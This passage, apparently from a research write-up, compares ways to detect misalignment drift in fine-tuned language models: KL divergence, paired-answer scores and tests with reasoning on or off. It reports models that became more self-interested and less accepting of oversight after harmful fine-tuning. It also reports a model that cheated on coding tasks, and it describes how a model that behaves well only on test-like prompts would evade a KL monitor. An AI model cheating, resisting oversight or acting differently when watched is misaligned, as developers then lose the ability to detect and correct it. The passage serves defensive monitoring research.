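| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Before choosing these questions, Kaplan ran a broader set covering seven dimensions of alignment on Qwen with reasoning on. After training on harmful advice alone, the overall score changed by −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to 2.4), which is not a detectable change. But scores fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight, though the oversight result was borderline. With equal weights, two such drops would lower the seven-part average by only about 5 points if the other scores stayed the same, and this run could reliably detect only overall changes of about 7.6 points or more. With new questions,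 the self-interest drop shrank to 12 points, as expected when dimensions are picked for having the largest changes.

If an update makes a model more self-interested but better at admitting mistakes, the two changes can cancel in an average of aligned answers, but both add to the average KL. An overall average KL also dilutes a change confined to two of seven groups of prompts, so the developer still needs a separate figure for each group.

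### With reasoning and without

When 75% of the training data was harmful, Qwen's drift was −1.2 points with reasoning on and −30.4 points with it off, using the same weights. On medical questions held out of training, the model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Anyone who tested it only with reasoning on would have concluded that the harmful data had no effect. But the internal reading for power-seeking, which Kaplan took before any reasoning, had moved 71% of the way to its value after fully harmful training.

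Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate run, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and then had the model answer. At 75% harmful data, the drift was −20.9 points with no reasoning and −4.7 with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Using 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence instead of reasoning also reduced the drift, from about −23 points to −15, although this effect was less certain.

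A classifier rated the model's reasoning aligned in 95% of cases at the 75% dose, and fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. So the model does not seem to have planned something bad and then concealed it.

Kaplan offers several explanations that could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed direct answers more than answers that follow reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's earlier safety training take effect again. And because reasoning raises the share of aligned answers in every version, it leaves less room for the versions to differ, although that alone can't account for 30 points. Training on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but Kaplan hasn't done this. The experiment also covers only one reasoning model of modest size.

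In a drift monitor, the reasoning mode is part of each reference prompt. With reasoning on, the first generated token usually belongs to the reasoning, so first-token KL doesn't measure how the answer begins. KL over the whole output includes every change in how the model reasons, and those changes can be large even after harmless training. The original Qwen almost never used up its limit of 8,000 tokens before answering. After training on correct advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, and after training on harmful advice, on 40%. A KL that includes the reasoning would probably be high for both trained versions and might separate them poorly.

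A developer also cannot drop the reasoning and compute KL over the final answers alone, because the probability of an answer is an average over every piece of reasoning that might come before it, and there are too many to sum. A developer can compute the KL of the answer after one given piece of reasoning. But if that reasoning comes from the vetted checkpoint, the updated model might not have produced it, and the KL may stay low even though the updated model's own reasoning would lead to a different answer.

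It's therefore safer to run the reference set with reasoning on and with it off, keeping separate stored responses, noise floors and tolerances for each mode. Direct answers are short and show more clearly what training did to the weights. Outputs with reasoning are closer to what users receive if the service always allows it. If the service limits reasoning to save money, the developer should also measure at that limit. We don't know whether KL with reasoning off would have detected the drift in Kaplan's models early, because nobody has reported KL for them. They would be good models to test, because their dispositions are already known at eleven doses, including zero.

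### Comparing paired answers

A developer who knows which change to look for can measure its direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did so with prompts that each had an aligned answer a and a misaligned answer m. For a model M, let q(y) be the average log-probability per token of an answer y to the prompt. Then

$$S_M=q_M(m)-q_M(a),\qquad \Delta S=S_{\text{updated}}-S_{\text{vetted}}$$

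A positive ΔS means that training has made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

Three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B were fine-tuned, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. The discovery pairs in the table were also used to locate the parts of the network involved in the misalignment. The last column gives the share of misaligned answers when each model wrote freely in reply to 168 prompts outside its training subject.

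| Harmful training | Mean ΔS, 50 discovery pairs | Mean ΔS, 10 validation pairs | Misaligned free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.448 | 0.290 | 26.8% |
| Financial | 0.470 | 0.296 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 0.412 | 0.290 | 27.3% |

A shift of 0.45 means that, on average, each token of the misaligned answer became about 1.6 times as likely relative to the tokens of the aligned answer. In every model, at least 49 of the 50 discovery pairs shifted in the harmful direction, as did nine of the ten validation pairs.

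The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, so the test may favour its wording. But the financial and sports models wrote none of the answers and shifted just as far, so the medical model's preference for its own text cannot fully explain the shift. A more serious problem is that Haseeb and Tahir trained a control model on correct medical advice but report only its preference after training, not the change from the original. It is therefore still unknown whether harmless training leaves ΔS near zero.

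KL and ΔS both use the log-ratio of the two versions' probabilities. KL averages this log-ratio over outputs, while ΔS is the difference between its values on two chosen answers. In the dangerous-request example, raising the probability of "Sure" from 10% to 20% gives a KL(updated‖vetted) of 0.044 nats, and lowering it from 10% to 2.4% gives the same KL. If "Sure" is the misaligned answer and "Sorry" the aligned one, ΔS is 0.81 in the first case and −1.50 in the second. A change of tone that affects both answers equally would raise KL but cancel out in ΔS.

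The paired measure also takes little compute. Because the texts are fixed, the developer only has to run each answer through each version once, with no sampling or judge. But averaging over tokens can hide a large change at a single token, as it does with KL. Suppose the chance of opening with "Sure" rises from 1% to 50%, the chance of opening with "Sorry" falls by the same amount, and nothing else changes. If the two answers are 100 tokens each, ΔS is only 0.046. Summing the log-probabilities instead gives 4.6 nats, but long answers then count for more.

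ΔS cannot detect a change that favours neither answer. For example, an update might lead the model to recommend its developer's products in reply to medical questions. If this makes the stored correct and harmful answers less likely per token by the same amount, ΔS is zero. KL on the same prompts would rise, because the model now produces something that neither answer contains. A positive ΔS also doesn't measure how often the model gives harmful answers, since it compares only two of the many texts the model could write.

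### Harms that nobody listed

The best argument for KL is that it needs no prior list of harms. Even lists written by experts leave things out. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It has no category for self-interest, the disposition that changed most clearly in Kaplan's experiments, and Kaplan's main tests have none for discrimination. Domingues and colleagues applied their benchmark to eight models and thirteen kinds of harmful training data, and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely across the eight behaviours. A developer who tests only for behaviours that have gone wrong before may well miss a new one.

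KL can still detect a change only on prompts where the change appears. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) gives an example from a model trained on insecure code. The model is asked to name one thing it wants, and its answer begins "I wish I could". Before that training, it most often continued with words such as "help" or "provide". Afterwards, the probability was spread across more words, including "control" and "erase". Measuring KL at that token would detect the change without any definition of misalignment. But few customers ask a coding assistant what it wishes for, so a random sample of their requests might contain no such question. The developer can add open-ended questions about the model's wishes, its power over others or its own shutdown, and doesn't need an answer key for them.

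Giordani also found that the misaligned model's probabilities resembled those of the base model, which had no chat training. He concludes that fine-tuning eroded the earlier alignment rather than teaching the model anything new. If he is right, a developer who still has the base model can use KL to learn something about the direction of a change, because on questions like this one KL(updated‖base) should fall as KL(updated‖vetted) rises. The detailed comparison covers only one question and answer, so this use of KL still needs testing.

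A model may also act differently on prompts that it recognises as tests. Kaplan had two judge models rate how test-like the questions looked, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Among the self-interest questions, drift was no smaller on those that looked most like tests, so recognition doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Kaplan did not study models that deliberately hide a change. If an updated model behaves like the vetted checkpoint whenever a prompt looks like a test, KL on those prompts will stay near the noise floor, even if the model treats real users differently.

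Models have a harder time recognising real user requests as tests than questions written for a test, which is another reason to draw a reference set from logged conversations. The set also has to cover the kind of work in which the behaviour occurs. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became broadly misaligned. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A reference set of only chat prompts could have missed the remaining misalignment.
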